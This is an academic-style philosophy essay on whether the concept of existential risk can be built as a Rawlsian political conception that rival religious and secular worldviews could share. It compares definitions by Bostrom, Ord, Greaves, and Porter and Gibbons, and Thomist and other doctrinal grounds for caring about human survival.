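# Existential risk as a political-liberal concept: can rival worldviews share one idea of human ruin?

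## Existential risk and Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently ruins humanity's future. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and badly designed artificial intelligence. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes that people increasingly appeal to the idea when they discuss how to manage new technologies.

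Extinction is easy to recognise, but calling a future ruined means judging it against some idea of a good one, and people take those ideas from religions and philosophies that contradict one another. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1987) addressed a similar problem: how citizens who will never agree about the meaning of life could still agree about justice, and for better reasons than fear or exhaustion. He answered that they could share a limited, political conception of justice that each of them supports from within their own outlook. The question is whether anyone can build the concept of existential risk in the same way.

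### What the usual definitions assume

Most later definitions of existential risk descend from the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans, it would not count our descendants' evolution into another species as a disaster in itself.

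Bostrom's revised 2013 definition, which Greaves quotes, covers humanity's premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" is needed because humanity will eventually die out anyway, at the latest when the universe runs down. "Desirable" narrows the potential that counts. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, as would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Ord later describes losing our potential as getting locked into "a bad set of futures".

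One of Bostrom's own cases raises the question of whose values determine what counts as an existential disaster. He imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and then uses surveillance or mind control to make its government permanent. He counts this as an existential disaster because it might "permanently put a lid on humanity's potential to develop to a posthuman level", meaning a stage at which technology has carried people far beyond present human capacities. He classes any stable social order that permanently stops technological progress the same way, so the case would count even without the mind control, which most readers will find repellent. Over some centuries, people everywhere might come to prefer a settled, devout, low-technology life, and live it decently until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. For someone who thinks humanity's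 purpose is to grow in power and understanding, nearly everything would have been lost. Many religious believers would say that humanity had at last fulfilled its purpose, and some environmentalists might agree.

Bostrom saw at least part of the difficulty. He conceded that we cannot tell which scenarios belong in one of his classes until we know what "desirable" means, though he added that some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. He also noted that many people alive today would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If "desirable" means desirable for them, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would count as a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would have died first. He called this a deep problem about value and left it unresolved.

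Perhaps "potential" could do the work without any appeal to values. Greaves tries out three readings. Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, and a totalitarian regime with a one per cent chance of being overthrown would leave this kind of potential intact, although it plainly ought to count as a catastrophe. It might mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity followed the best possible course. That reading leaves out too much, since many of the feared scenarios are feared exactly because humanity would not follow that course. The reading she accepts is expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. On one version of her definition, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

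E(V, p) − E(V, p_C) > α × [E(V, p) − E(V, p_X)]

Here V assigns a value to each possible future, and p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports. The terms p_C and p_X are those probabilities adjusted to what would follow if C or X happened, respectively, where X is immediate and painless extinction. The fraction α is large, say 0.5 or 0.9. An event qualifies when the loss of value it would cause is a large part of the loss that extinction would cause.

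The formula depends on values because someone has to supply V. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.9 and that a transhumanist, who hopes technology will lift people beyond their biological limits, scores our present prospects at 100, extinction at 0 and the devout, low-technology world at 5. That world is a loss of 95, which exceeds the threshold of 90, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. A believer who scores the same world at 120 sees no loss. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. The formula also measures losses against extinction, as Greaves acknowledges. For a person who thinks extinction would be no loss, the right-hand side falls to zero and the definition no longer picks out large disasters.

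Greaves adds that people with different values will disagree no matter how existential catastrophe is defined. Either they agree on which events are existential catastrophes and dispute how bad those events are, or they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and dispute which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either. A concept on Rawls's model would require people to agree both on which events qualify and, each for their own reasons, that those events are terrible.

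In a 2019 talk, Ord said he had looked for many ways in which people of different backgrounds and traditions could find the central idea compelling. He offered five separate moral grounds for it, among them duties to past generations and the demands of virtue. This is close to Rawls in spirit, but Ord gives several reasons to accept a concept whose content stays fixed, whereas Rawls worked on the content itself. If the content favours one outlook, extra reasons to accept it will not remove the bias.

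### Rawls's problem and his materials

Rawls began from the observation that people with freedom of conscience and speech arrive at different religions and philosophies and go on disagreeing. He traced this disagreement to the Wars of Religion that followed the Reformation and to the toleration that grew out of them. He thought it was permanent, because only the oppressive use of state power could hold a whole society to a single doctrine.

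In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls explained why the disagreement need not come from stupidity or bad faith. Evidence is often complex and conflicting, people who accept the same considerations weigh them differently, most of our moral concepts are vague at the edges, and people's judgments are shaped by their whole experience of life. Rawls called these sources of disagreement the burdens of judgment. He used the term reasonable pluralism for lasting disagreement among people who are willing to cooperate on fair terms. The burdens seem to affect judgments about the proper destiny of the species at least as much as judgments about any other subject.

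Rawls calls the things people disagree about "comprehensive doctrines". A doctrine is comprehensive when it includes a view of what is valuable in human life and what sort of person one should be, so that it guides conduct well beyond politics. Catholicism and utilitarianism are examples, and Rawls also included the liberalism of Immanuel Kant, with its ideal of autonomy, and that of John Stuart Mill, with its ideal of individuality. This matters for existential risk because it means that secular, progressive ideals are not exempt. If Mill's individuality is too sectarian to be the public basis of a constitution, it is hard to see how the ideal of a humanity that outgrows its biology could be the public basis of anything.

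A political conception, in Rawls's sense, could serve instead. It applies only to a society's main political, social and economic institutions, and it presupposes, as far as possible, no wider doctrine. It draws its content from ideas already present in the public culture of a democracy, such as the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. Rawls calls a conception that people can state and defend in this way "freestanding". Fabian Freyenhagen's *Taking reasonable pluralism seriously* (2011), a critical but careful reading, distinguishes two things the word covers. The conception takes no side on ethical matters outside politics, such as whether surfing or monastic devotion is the better life. It also takes no side in philosophical disputes about the nature of truth or the source of moral obligation. It is still a moral conception, since it rests on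 values and principles and not on anyone's interests.

Rawls admitted that we cannot always stay silent on deep questions. If someone insists that the salvation of a whole people depends on a political question and is worth a civil war, the defender of toleration has to deny it, and that denial asserts something about religion. Rawls advised asking "what is the least that must be asserted", and in what form it would be least controversial. Anyone who wants a thin concept of existential risk, one that relies on few contested values, can ask nearly the same question.

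The conception must be accompanied by what Rawls called public reason. When citizens settle basic political questions, they should justify their positions by reasons that people of other doctrines can be expected to accept. On matters of fact, they should rely on common sense and on scientific findings that are not controversial. Rawls called an agreement on justice "worthless" without such shared rules, because nobody could tell what it requires in a given case. He used the same reasoning against utilitarianism as a public standard, arguing that its calculations are so speculative and complex that citizens with conflicting interests are bound to distrust one another's results. Estimates of expected value over the whole future of humanity seem at least as open to that objection.

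Public reason is also limited to the constitution and basic questions of justice, which leaves people free to argue from scripture or from Mill in their churches, universities and private lives. Even within politics, Rawls thought that only a few questions of justice have a generally acceptable answer, and that political wisdom lies in finding those few and the most urgent among them. He gave policy on the use of nuclear weapons as one example of a question that would stay controversial. So he did not expect public reason to settle one of the standard problems of existential risk, although people might still use it to agree on what they were trying to avoid.

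### Consensus and truce

An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposed doctrines support the same political conception, each for moral reasons drawn from their own doctrine. Rawls compared the conception to a theorem that can be derived from different sets of axioms. His model case has three parties. A religious believer supports liberal institutions because her understanding of faith requires that faith be free. A follower of Kant or Mill derives the same institutions from autonomy or individuality. The third person has no worked-out system but finds that the conception's political values, such as fairness and mutual respect, normally outweigh whatever competes with them.

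Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, or truce. His standard example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two rival states. Each state keeps to the treaty because breaking it is not in the state's interest, and would drop it if that changed.

Religious toleration illustrates the difference. In the sixteenth century Catholics and Protestants alike held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither side could win. Had either become dominant, it would have ended toleration and believed it was right to do so. The believer in the model case also lives in peace with her neighbours, and in an ordinary year an observer might see no difference between the two situations. But she would keep toleration even if her side gained a majority, because her reasons for it have nothing to do with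 the balance of forces. Rawls made this the test of a real consensus, which must be stable "with respect to changes in the distribution of power".

Rawls also thought that a truce could grow into a consensus. Most people's doctrines are loose and incomplete, so they can come to value a fair arrangement for what it does before working out how it fits with their other beliefs. If they later find a conflict, they may well adjust the doctrine and keep the arrangement. Decades of cooperation also build trust, and it becomes difficult to believe that people one has long dealt with fairly are damned.

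Freyenhagen divides Rawls's justification into three steps. People first develop a conception from shared ideas and check that it is coherent and complete enough for its purpose. Each person then asks whether their own doctrine allows them to support it and to give it priority when it conflicts with other things the doctrine values. Finally, people find out that most of the others have reached the same result. Freyenhagen doubts the second step. Rawls says that political values are very great and not easily overridden, but Freyenhagen objects that this is insistence rather than argument. If Rawls means that people who rank these values lower endanger social order, he is appealing to prudence, which supports only a truce. Freyenhagen thinks a more modest arrangement, such as an agreement to avoid great evils, could secure much the same goods.

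That suggestion seems well suited to existential risk and may be the best hope for a shared concept, but it carries a danger. Rawls opened his essay by contrasting his project with that of Thomas Hobbes, who thought a divided society could agree only on the basis of self-interest, above all the fear of death. An agreement to prevent human extinction could easily be of Hobbes's kind. It might even be stable, since people still want to stay alive when their party wins power. But fear for one's own life gives nobody a reason to worry about a catastrophe three centuries away, and little reason to worry about futures in which people survive under conditions that some of us would call ruin. An agreement that covers these cases has to be moral.

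### From one democracy to the world

The analogy is imperfect. Rawls wanted agreement on principles of justice, which specify what institutions owe citizens. Existential risk, by contrast, is a concept that separates events that would ruin humanity's future from those that would not. Two governments could classify every event identically and still disagree completely about how much to spend on prevention. In one way this makes agreement easier, because people may accept a classification more readily than a duty. But a concept used to identify the worst things that could happen has considerable moral weight even before anyone attaches a principle to it.

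Bostrom argued in 2002 that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse failing to act against a major existential risk, and that states might have to use pre-emptive force against a country that refused to regulate a technology able to destroy the biosphere. He was thinking of runaway nanotechnology and did not propose force against religious movements. But the term "existential risk" covers a permanent religious world order as well as the destruction of the biosphere, so a believer might reasonably ask which of these risks will one day be used to justify force. Rawls demands justification because states coerce people who do not share the doctrine of those in power, so his demand also applies when the ground for coercion is existential risk.

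The change of scale is the harder problem. Rawls wrote about a constitutional democracy whose citizens, as he put it, had inherited three centuries of democratic thought and constitutional practice. His method depends on that inheritance because he meant to build his conception from ideas those citizens already shared. Humanity as a whole has no constitution and no common political tradition. Many states are not democracies, and many people would not accept even the idea of citizens as free and equal in Rawls's sense. He could restrict his consensus to doctrines likely to thrive in a just democracy, but a concept of human ruin concerns everybody, including people who live under other institutions and hold doctrines that a just democracy might have moderated.

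Rawls did mean to extend his approach beyond a single society. In a footnote to the 1987 essay he named relations between states as one of the most important cases to which a conception of justice might extend. He agreed with Kant that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or the scene of endless civil wars, so he proposed to look for principles to regulate a confederation. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he asked which principles liberal peoples could share with "decent" peoples who are not liberal. This is a precedent for working beyond one society, but the principles he thought such peoples could share are much thinner than the ones he defended for a democracy. One should therefore expect a global concept of existential catastrophe to be thinner than what a single democracy could agree on.

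Agreements among states are usually treaties, and Rawls uses a treaty as his example of a modus vivendi. Even a text that every government has signed is therefore weak evidence of a moral consensus, because the signatories might abandon it if they no longer needed one another.

### Four tests

Rawls's framework yields four tests for a political-liberal concept of existential risk. These tests conflict, because removing any contested value to make the concept easier to share will probably leave some hard case unsettled.

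1. The concept is freestanding. A person can state it and argue for it without premises that belong to one comprehensive doctrine. It fails if its list of catastrophes makes sense only to someone who already accepts total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives, or who already shares the transhumanist's hopes.

2. Reasonable doctrines endorse it for moral reasons of their own. It is not enough that their adherents put up with the concept or find it useful in negotiations. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian should each be able to explain, in the terms of their own doctrine, why the events it covers would be a moral disaster and why that concern should hold its place when it conflicts with other things they value.

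3. The agreement survives shifts in power. If one party came to dominate, it would go on using the same concept, and would not redraw the list of catastrophes so that its rivals' hopes for the future appeared there. This is difficult to observe directly, and the evidence will mostly be indirect: the reasons people give, and what they have done when they had the upper hand.

4. The concept is definite enough to guide judgment. People who accept it can apply it to a particular scenario, by means of common sense and uncontroversial science, and mostly reach the same verdict. "Something terrible for humanity" would win assent almost anywhere, but it could not tell two people who disagreed about the devout, low-technology world which of them was right, or even whether the case fell outside the concept altogether.

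## Defining ruin as the loss of citizens' moral powers

The most direct way to make existential risk a Rawlsian concept is to take its values from Rawls's account of the citizen. In *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) do this by replacing humanity's long-term potential in Ord's definition with the two capacities that Rawls called the moral powers. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise these powers.

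One moral power is a capacity for a sense of justice, which lets people understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is a capacity for a conception of the good, which lets them form a view of what makes life worth living, revise it, and pursue it sensibly over a lifetime. Rawls thought that every citizen has a fundamental interest in developing and using both, whatever else they want.

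### What the definition covers

Extinction qualifies as ruin because the dead have no moral powers. Porter and Gibbons also include a worldwide system of oppression from which humanity could never recover. They think it plausible that people living under it could neither judge the justice of their institutions nor pursue their own ideas of a good life. The same loss therefore explains both kinds of catastrophe, without any need to add up welfare. If people keep their moral powers in a future with a trillion people and in one with a billion, neither future counts as ruin. The definition also doesn't require the values V in Greaves's formula, because it doesn't rank futures.

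The devout, low-technology world shows the advantage of this definition. Suppose its people hold their faith freely, argue about whether their laws are fair, and can leave the faith if they stop believing. Their moral powers are intact, so no existential catastrophe has occurred, even if technology never advances again. If the rulers maintain the order by mind control, an existential catastrophe has occurred. Bostrom put both versions in the same class. The transhumanist may still regard the first version as a terrible waste and campaign against it, but has to present that judgment as based on one conception of the good among others.

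It is less clear how much oppression it takes to destroy the moral powers. Rawls held, roughly, that a liberty is basic if citizens need it to develop or exercise these powers. Jason Brennan argues in *Against the Moral Powers Test of Basic Liberty* that only a small amount of liberty clearly passes this test, too little to make a society liberal. If so, a fairly brutal regime could last forever without destroying anyone's moral powers. Soviet history seems to support this, since dissidents had a keen sense of justice and firm views about how to live even though the state did a great deal to discourage both.

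Porter and Gibbons could answer that their definition mentions exercising the powers as well as developing them, and that a dissident in a labour camp can barely exercise hers. But people can exercise their powers to different degrees, and Porter and Gibbons do not say how far this exercise must shrink before the reduction counts as destruction. Without that threshold, we cannot apply the definition to an ordinary permanent dictatorship.

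### The argument from the original position

Porter and Gibbons also argue that citizens reasoning fairly would have to care about existential risk, whatever their religion or philosophy. They rely on Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people must agree on principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil hides their personal characteristics, their conceptions of the good and their historical circumstances. They still know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics, and that they have a fundamental interest in exercising their moral powers. A woman who does not know whether she is rich or poor, Muslim or atheist, cannot choose principles to favour her own position.

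Rawls calls these people the parties. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would then allow social and economic inequalities only if people competed for positions on fair terms and the worst off benefited.

Since the veil of ignorance hides only particulars, the parties can know that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end humanity. They do not need to know how likely that is. Rawls limited the parties to well-established, uncontroversial facts. Porter and Gibbons think the basic facts about existential risk meet that standard, though they list the status of misaligned artificial intelligence among the details still open to debate.

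The parties know that they are all contemporaries, but they do not know which generation they belong to. This stops them from favouring the present, because any distant century may turn out to be their own. It less obviously gives them a reason to make sacrifices for the future. As Rawls saw, the parties cannot change whether earlier generations saved for them. Whether or not those generations did, the parties seem to do best by saving nothing.

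In 1971 Rawls avoided this problem by stipulating that the parties care about their descendants. Critics called the stipulation ad hoc. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, add that it gives the wrong reason for concern. Suppose one person plants a bomb in a park that kills several children, and another plants a time bomb there that kills several children generations later. Most people would condemn both acts for the same reason. But on Rawls's first account, the later children matter only through a chain of affection that begins with someone alive today.

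Rawls later dropped the stipulation. He instead required the parties to choose a principle they would want all previous generations to have followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that the resulting just savings principle applies in two stages. Until a society has the means to support just institutions, each generation must save towards them. Once those institutions are secure, justice requires no further accumulation, and each generation need only leave its successors able to maintain them.

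Porter and Gibbons extend this principle to existential risk. Rawls never discussed existential risk, but he named the conservation of natural resources and "a reasonable genetic policy" as further questions of justice between generations. Porter and Gibbons argue that if each generation must do its share to preserve a just society, it must also do something to prevent events that would permanently end that society. No generation would want to face great danger because of its predecessors' negligence.

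They find further support in a principle that Rawls mentions only briefly. It requires a society to meet its citizens' basic needs, at least as far as this is necessary for them to understand and use their rights. Rawls gave this principle what he called lexical priority, which means that a society must satisfy it before the others, including the one that secures the basic liberties. Someone who is starving can make little use of a right to vote. Existential catastrophes threaten food, shelter and life, so the parties would put preventing them near the top of their concerns.

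The last part of the argument does not depend on future generations. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. Porter and Gibbons say that even if the true figure were ten times lower, no generation would want principles that hindered its own efforts to survive. This part would hold even if the generations were not moral equals. Philosophers usually assume that generations are moral equals, but Floris (2026) points out that they have largely neglected what grounds this equality, and develops a theory on which present and distant future people are not moral equals.

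The parties want to protect each citizen's life and moral powers and are not concerned with total well-being, so this argument is not utilitarian. Porter and Gibbons also ask whether justice requires democracy if voters neglect such risks, but one can accept their account of existential risk and reject what they say about democracy.

### Must there be successors?

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Under Porter and Gibbons's definition, this is an existential catastrophe because nobody remains who could have moral powers. Yet their argument does little to explain what is wrong with this outcome. Nobody need go hungry or die young, and people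 have a thousand years to use their moral powers. The savings principle specifies what a generation must leave to its successors, but this generation has no successors.

Perhaps the duty to save for successors includes a duty to ensure that there are successors. Rawls's remarks on this are mixed. *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers* (Meijers 2017) collects many of them. Rawls described a political society as a scheme of cooperation with "no time at which it is expected to wind up its affairs", and he wrote that families must raise citizens "in appropriate numbers to maintain an enduring society", which suggests a duty to keep the society going. But in a 1972 letter to the economist Partha Dasgupta, he admitted to "considerable unease" about applying his theory to population size.

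Meijers argues that a Rawlsian should accept a rising or falling population as long as society can keep meeting basic needs and maintaining just institutions, and should see no intrinsic value in having more people. He imagines a generation of ten million that spends its inheritance on champagne and fireworks, leaving a world that can support only one million people, but has so few children that the next generation numbers exactly one million. The requirement to meet basic needs gives no ground for objecting to this. He adds that such a rapid collapse in population might endanger just institutions, but that a controlled depopulation may be permissible.

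Meijers does not consider a population decline that ends in extinction. A society that shrank gently to nothing over ten generations and looked after its last members would have met everyone's basic needs. His requirement that just institutions continue would forbid this ending only if such institutions matter even when nobody lives under them, a view he mentions as one option but does not defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point using the theory of rights. Possible people have no right to exist, so a theory that requires only that everyone who lives has enough may give no reason to prefer a flourishing future to an empty one.

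The non-identity problem makes this harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes a widely shared intuition that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Now suppose a government adopts a cheap energy policy that leaves dangerous waste for later centuries. The policy also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. (The European Commission estimates that its Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births.) After two hundred years, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a cleaner policy. If these later people have lives worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, so it is hard to say whom it wronged. Extinction is the extreme case, since the people it prevents never exist.

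Porter and Gibbons reply that obligations to the future arise from social justice itself, understood as fair cooperation across generations, rather than from the claims of particular future individuals. On this view, a generation that passes on an ever higher probability of catastrophe goes against the spirit of that cooperation. This deals fairly well with the nuclear waste case, because whoever lives later, regardless of who they turn out to be, inherits a danger that fair terms would not have allowed.

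Some critics deny that any such cooperation exists. Hubin argued in *Justice and future generations* (1976) that generations whose lives do not overlap lack the relation on which a social contract depends. Even if they can cooperate, cooperation needs participants. A generation can treat its successors unfairly by leaving them a danger, but if it has no successors, it is hard to see whom it has treated unfairly. David Heyd argues in *A Value or an Obligation?* that Rawls never directly addressed the identity of possible future people, so nobody can fully determine how they enter the original position.

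The original position itself creates a further problem, because the parties to it already exist. In *The good news about just saving*, a talk on Rawls's savings principle, Mogensen observes that nothing the parties could learn about their predecessors' behaviour would make them more or less confident of being alive. He is discussing savings, but the same seems true of extinction risks. Whatever risks earlier generations took with human survival, the parties know that humanity survived, and they may even be richer because nobody spent money on precautions. They would object to inheriting the weapons and pathogens, and to belonging to the generation that dies. But they would object almost as strongly to a disaster that killed the same number of people and left a few survivors to rebuild. So the argument gives them a reason to prevent mass death, but little reason to treat extinction as a special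 kind of loss.

Inescapable tyranny is different because people can be born into it. A party who does not know her generation may live centuries after the takeover, so she has strong reason to want her ancestors to have prevented it. The original position therefore gives better support to including tyranny in the definition, which is the part people are more likely to dispute.

One of Mogensen's arguments might help with extinction. It responds to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who asks what happens if the parties can choose a principle requiring every generation to consume everything and leave no descendants. If they chose it, theirs would be the only generation, so they could consume everything themselves. Mogensen answers with evidential decision theory, under which people should pick the option they would be happiest to learn they had picked. The parties would be happier to learn that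 they had picked a principle of saving, since they might then be living late in the history of a rich society. If they had picked the principle of no descendants, they would learn that they belonged to the first and poorest generation.

On this reasoning, the parties want many generations because they want good odds of belonging to a prosperous one. This is an odd reason for having successors, and it would disappear if the parties expected later generations to be poorer than earlier ones.

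### Animals and people without the moral powers

Some human beings lack the moral powers, and on most views so do all other animals. Arrhenius and Andersson note that Rawls included everyone who has the capacity for moral personality, whether or not they have developed it yet. This includes children but still leaves out people with the most severe intellectual disabilities.

DeGrazia (2012), writing about another theory of justice, criticises the assumption that the beings who have moral responsibilities are exactly the beings who have moral status. He grants that the assumption is tidy and at first looks fair, because anyone who benefits from morality also carries its burdens. But he finds the conclusion that those who are not moral agents are not owed justice particularly problematic. A baby born with severe brain damage can suffer and has done nothing to forfeit anyone's concern.

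Leaving out those without the moral powers hardly changes the verdict on extinction. The definition concerns the abilities of humanity as a whole, and an event that killed everyone would also kill disabled people who lack these powers, though their deaths would not be part of why it counts as a catastrophe. The omission can change the verdict if humanity survives. A permanent society might be fair to its citizens but keep hundreds of billions of animals in factory farms. Another might shut away everyone without the moral powers in misery. Neither would be an existential catastrophe under this definition, because the citizens keep their own powers, but some utilitarians would think the first worse than extinction.

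A Rawlsian can say that a definition of existential catastrophe need not include every terrible future, and that people have duties to animals that are not duties of justice. These points are reasonable, but they will not satisfy anyone whose doctrine puts animal suffering near the centre of ethics.

### Whose picture of the person?

The definition depends on Rawls's picture of citizens as free. Arrhenius and Andersson explain that such citizens can revise or abandon their conception of the good, make claims on their institutions in their own right, and take responsibility for their aims. The American philosopher Michael Sandel objected that our deepest commitments come from our communities and partly make us who we are. He thought that people who saw themselves as free in Rawls's way would be "wholly without character, without moral depth".

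Many religious traditionalists would agree with at least some of this, and might see the capacity to revise one's faith mainly as exposure to temptation. In a third version of the devout world, nobody uses force or mind control, but children receive such a complete religious upbringing that after some centuries no one can conceive of leaving the faith. People there seem to have permanently lost the ability to revise their conception of the good. This looks like an existential catastrophe under Porter and Gibbons's definition, though a believer might regard it as salvation.

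Rawls had a reply to objections of this kind in his 1985 article *Justice As Fairness*, where he proposed to "apply the principle of toleration to philosophy itself", so that the public conception of justice would be political and not metaphysical. His picture of people describes them only as citizens and is not a theory of what a self really is. A monk can therefore believe that his vow is the deepest truth about him and still support a law that lets him leave the monastery.

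This reply works well for a constitution, because there the picture only determines how the state may treat people. A definition of ruin needs the picture for something larger, to identify what must survive if humanity's future is not to be ruined. The monk would have to agree that everyone losing the ability to leave the faith would be a disaster of the same kind as extinction, which is hard to accept merely as a view about citizenship. He could much more easily agree that nobody may bring about such a world by force.

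The reply also ties the concept to a particular time. Arrhenius and Andersson point out that Rawls draws his account of citizens' needs from the beliefs of present democracies, and that later people may interpret freedom and equality differently or give them up. They imagine Ada, born while a society is still a liberal democracy, and Bea, born after it has become authoritarian and its ideals have changed. It seems clear that we owe Bea as much as Ada, but the reason cannot be that her society shares our ideals.

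Under permanent tyranny, Bea's situation would never end. Anyone who calls her world ruined is claiming that human beings need certain things in every society, including societies that would deny it. This claim goes beyond the shared democratic ideas on which Rawls wanted to build, but a concept meant for the whole world may have to go beyond them.

If the claim has to hold everywhere, it would be safer to define the moral powers modestly, as the ability to tell fair dealing from unfair and to care how one's life goes. People of very different faiths could regard the permanent loss of this ability as a catastrophe, but few tyrannies short of mind control would cause it. A richer definition would include the freedom to question one's whole way of life. Many more tyrannies would then count as destroying the moral powers, and so would some societies whose members thought themselves blessed.

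## How different doctrines reach concern for human survival

Porter and Gibbons derive concern for human survival from a single view of the citizen. This may be a stronger assumption than the problem requires. Catholics, utilitarians and people who live for art all seem to have some reason to want humanity to continue. If they do, they can share this concern without accepting Rawls's view of the person.

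### Almost any good needs someone alive

The simplest argument of this kind comes from Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*. Imagine someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. She could spend her days in galleries or earn money to support painters, but she also has a reason to think about how the world might end, since nobody can enjoy art once everyone is dead. Leech sets the reasoning out in three steps:

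1. Aesthetic experience is good in itself.
2. The extinction of life would destroy all aesthetic experience and prevent any more.
3. It is therefore good to make extinction less likely, at the very least so that aesthetic experience stays possible.

Leech then replaces aesthetic experience with a blank and borrows from Caspar Oesterheld a list of well over a hundred things that people might fill it with. The list includes friendship, monogamy, punctuality, communism and property. Rawls similarly listed "primary goods", such as liberties and income, which citizens need whatever else they want from life. Being alive looks like the clearest example.

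So far the argument shows only that the end of the world would be bad from many points of view, which Leech admits is unsurprising. To show that preventing it should come first, the argument also needs extinction to be fairly likely in the near future and our efforts to be able to reduce the risk. Leech thinks there are good reasons to take both claims seriously, and that if they hold, one lifetime spent promoting art directly is unlikely to outweigh all the art of the future. Finding the subject too uncertain is not a reason to dismiss the argument, because a very uncertain risk is not necessarily an improbable one. Leech has only 70 per cent confidence in the argument.

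Leech also lists the people who can ignore existential risk: nihilists, egoists, people who think that duties to those close to them outweigh duties to any number of strangers, people who want only a certain amount of some good, and anyone more than 99 per cent sure that nothing we do will affect extinction. Leech considered exempting people who care only about effects on particular individuals. But if the chance of extinction within the next eighty years is even one per cent or so, these people probably have to act for the sake of those already alive.

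The most important exemption rests on a distinction Leech takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A person can promote a value by making it more common, or honour it by acting in accordance with it. Someone who promotes honesty might tell one lie to prevent five others, while someone who honours it will not lie, however many lies other people tell as a result. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, think we should promote what is good. Kantians, Aristotelians and many religious people think we should honour at least some values. On their view, we have no duty to prevent extinction just because it would destroy all future honesty, unless preventing extinction is itself a duty or a virtue, or fits easily into one.

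This exemption covers most of the people Rawls hoped to reconcile. A shared concept needs the agreement of the Catholic, the Kantian and the utilitarian, but only the utilitarian clearly has to accept the argument, so the Catholic and the Kantian need their own reasons to agree.

### Debts, virtues and the silence of the universe

Ord's five grounds in *The Precipice* go some way towards giving different doctrines reasons to care about human survival. Two of them concern people's lives. Sudden extinction would kill billions of people now living, which would be the worst tragedy in history even if we gave no thought to posterity. It would also prevent nearly all the human lives and happiness that might ever exist. Utilitarians will put most weight on this second loss.

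Ord's other arguments suit people who are less inclined to add up the value at stake. Earlier generations left us their languages, knowledge and art, and began projects that no generation could finish alone, such as ending war and understanding the universe. Ord thinks we owe it to our children and grandchildren to pass this inheritance on. He adds that we may have duties to acknowledge and remedy past horrors, which would be impossible if humanity died out. He also appeals to virtue, treating humanity as a single agent living through all of history, now something like an adolescent whose strength has outgrown its judgment. A species that gambled its whole future for the convenience of one generation would lack prudence and patience. Finally, we may be the only intelligent beings in the universe, and so the only ones able to understand it or to protect the rest of life on Earth.

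*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) gives a backward-looking reason to care about human survival. It argues that even if everyone alive freely agreed to end the human race, doing so would wrong our forebears who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. The political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has questioned this, and it does seem to depend on what the sacrifice was for. A soldier who died to save a city's children still saved them, even if their great-grandchildren choose not to have children. Someone who gave up a comfortable life to help build a cathedral meant to stand for all time has a stronger complaint.

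### A Thomist argument

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, makes a much fuller case from inside one doctrine. He begins with the utilitarian's arithmetic. If humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a century, there will be 100 million billion future people. On this reasoning, raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point is worth about as much as saving a billion lives. Riedener thinks that followers of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, can reach a similar concern without this calculation.

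His first argument uses natural law. Aquinas held that we can learn something of God's plan for us from our natural inclinations. One of these, shared with other animals, is to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate, since the duty to procreate falls on people collectively. But if humanity destroyed itself, the whole species would fail in this duty, with no chance to make amends. It would also fail in every other earthly purpose God gave it, because all of them require living people.

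The second argument concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. Proud people aim above their station, and the worst of them claim powers that belong to God, such as the power to decide who lives and who dies. Most ways we might destroy ourselves involve a technology we wrongly thought we had mastered. Our extinction would therefore show that we had overrated our powers, and it would amount to deciding matters of life and death on an astronomical scale.

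Riedener's third argument is that, on Aquinas's view, human extinction would remove a whole category of goodness from creation. Aquinas taught that human beings alone among bodily creatures can know the truth about God, and that God made them in his image for this reason. He would therefore see a difference in kind between a world of flourishing societies and a world containing one lizard mildly enjoying the sun, whereas a utilitarian sees only a difference of degree.

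Many Christians now reject some conclusions Aquinas drew from these ideas, such as those about contraception and the treatment of animals. Riedener argues that more moderate readings of the same ideas still give us reason not to destroy ourselves.

He then considers the reply that God would never let it happen. He answers that Christians also believe God governs the roads, yet they still check their brakes. Scripture offers little reassurance either. God promises Noah that no flood will again destroy all life, but in Revelation the nations gather for war just before the earth and the heavens vanish.

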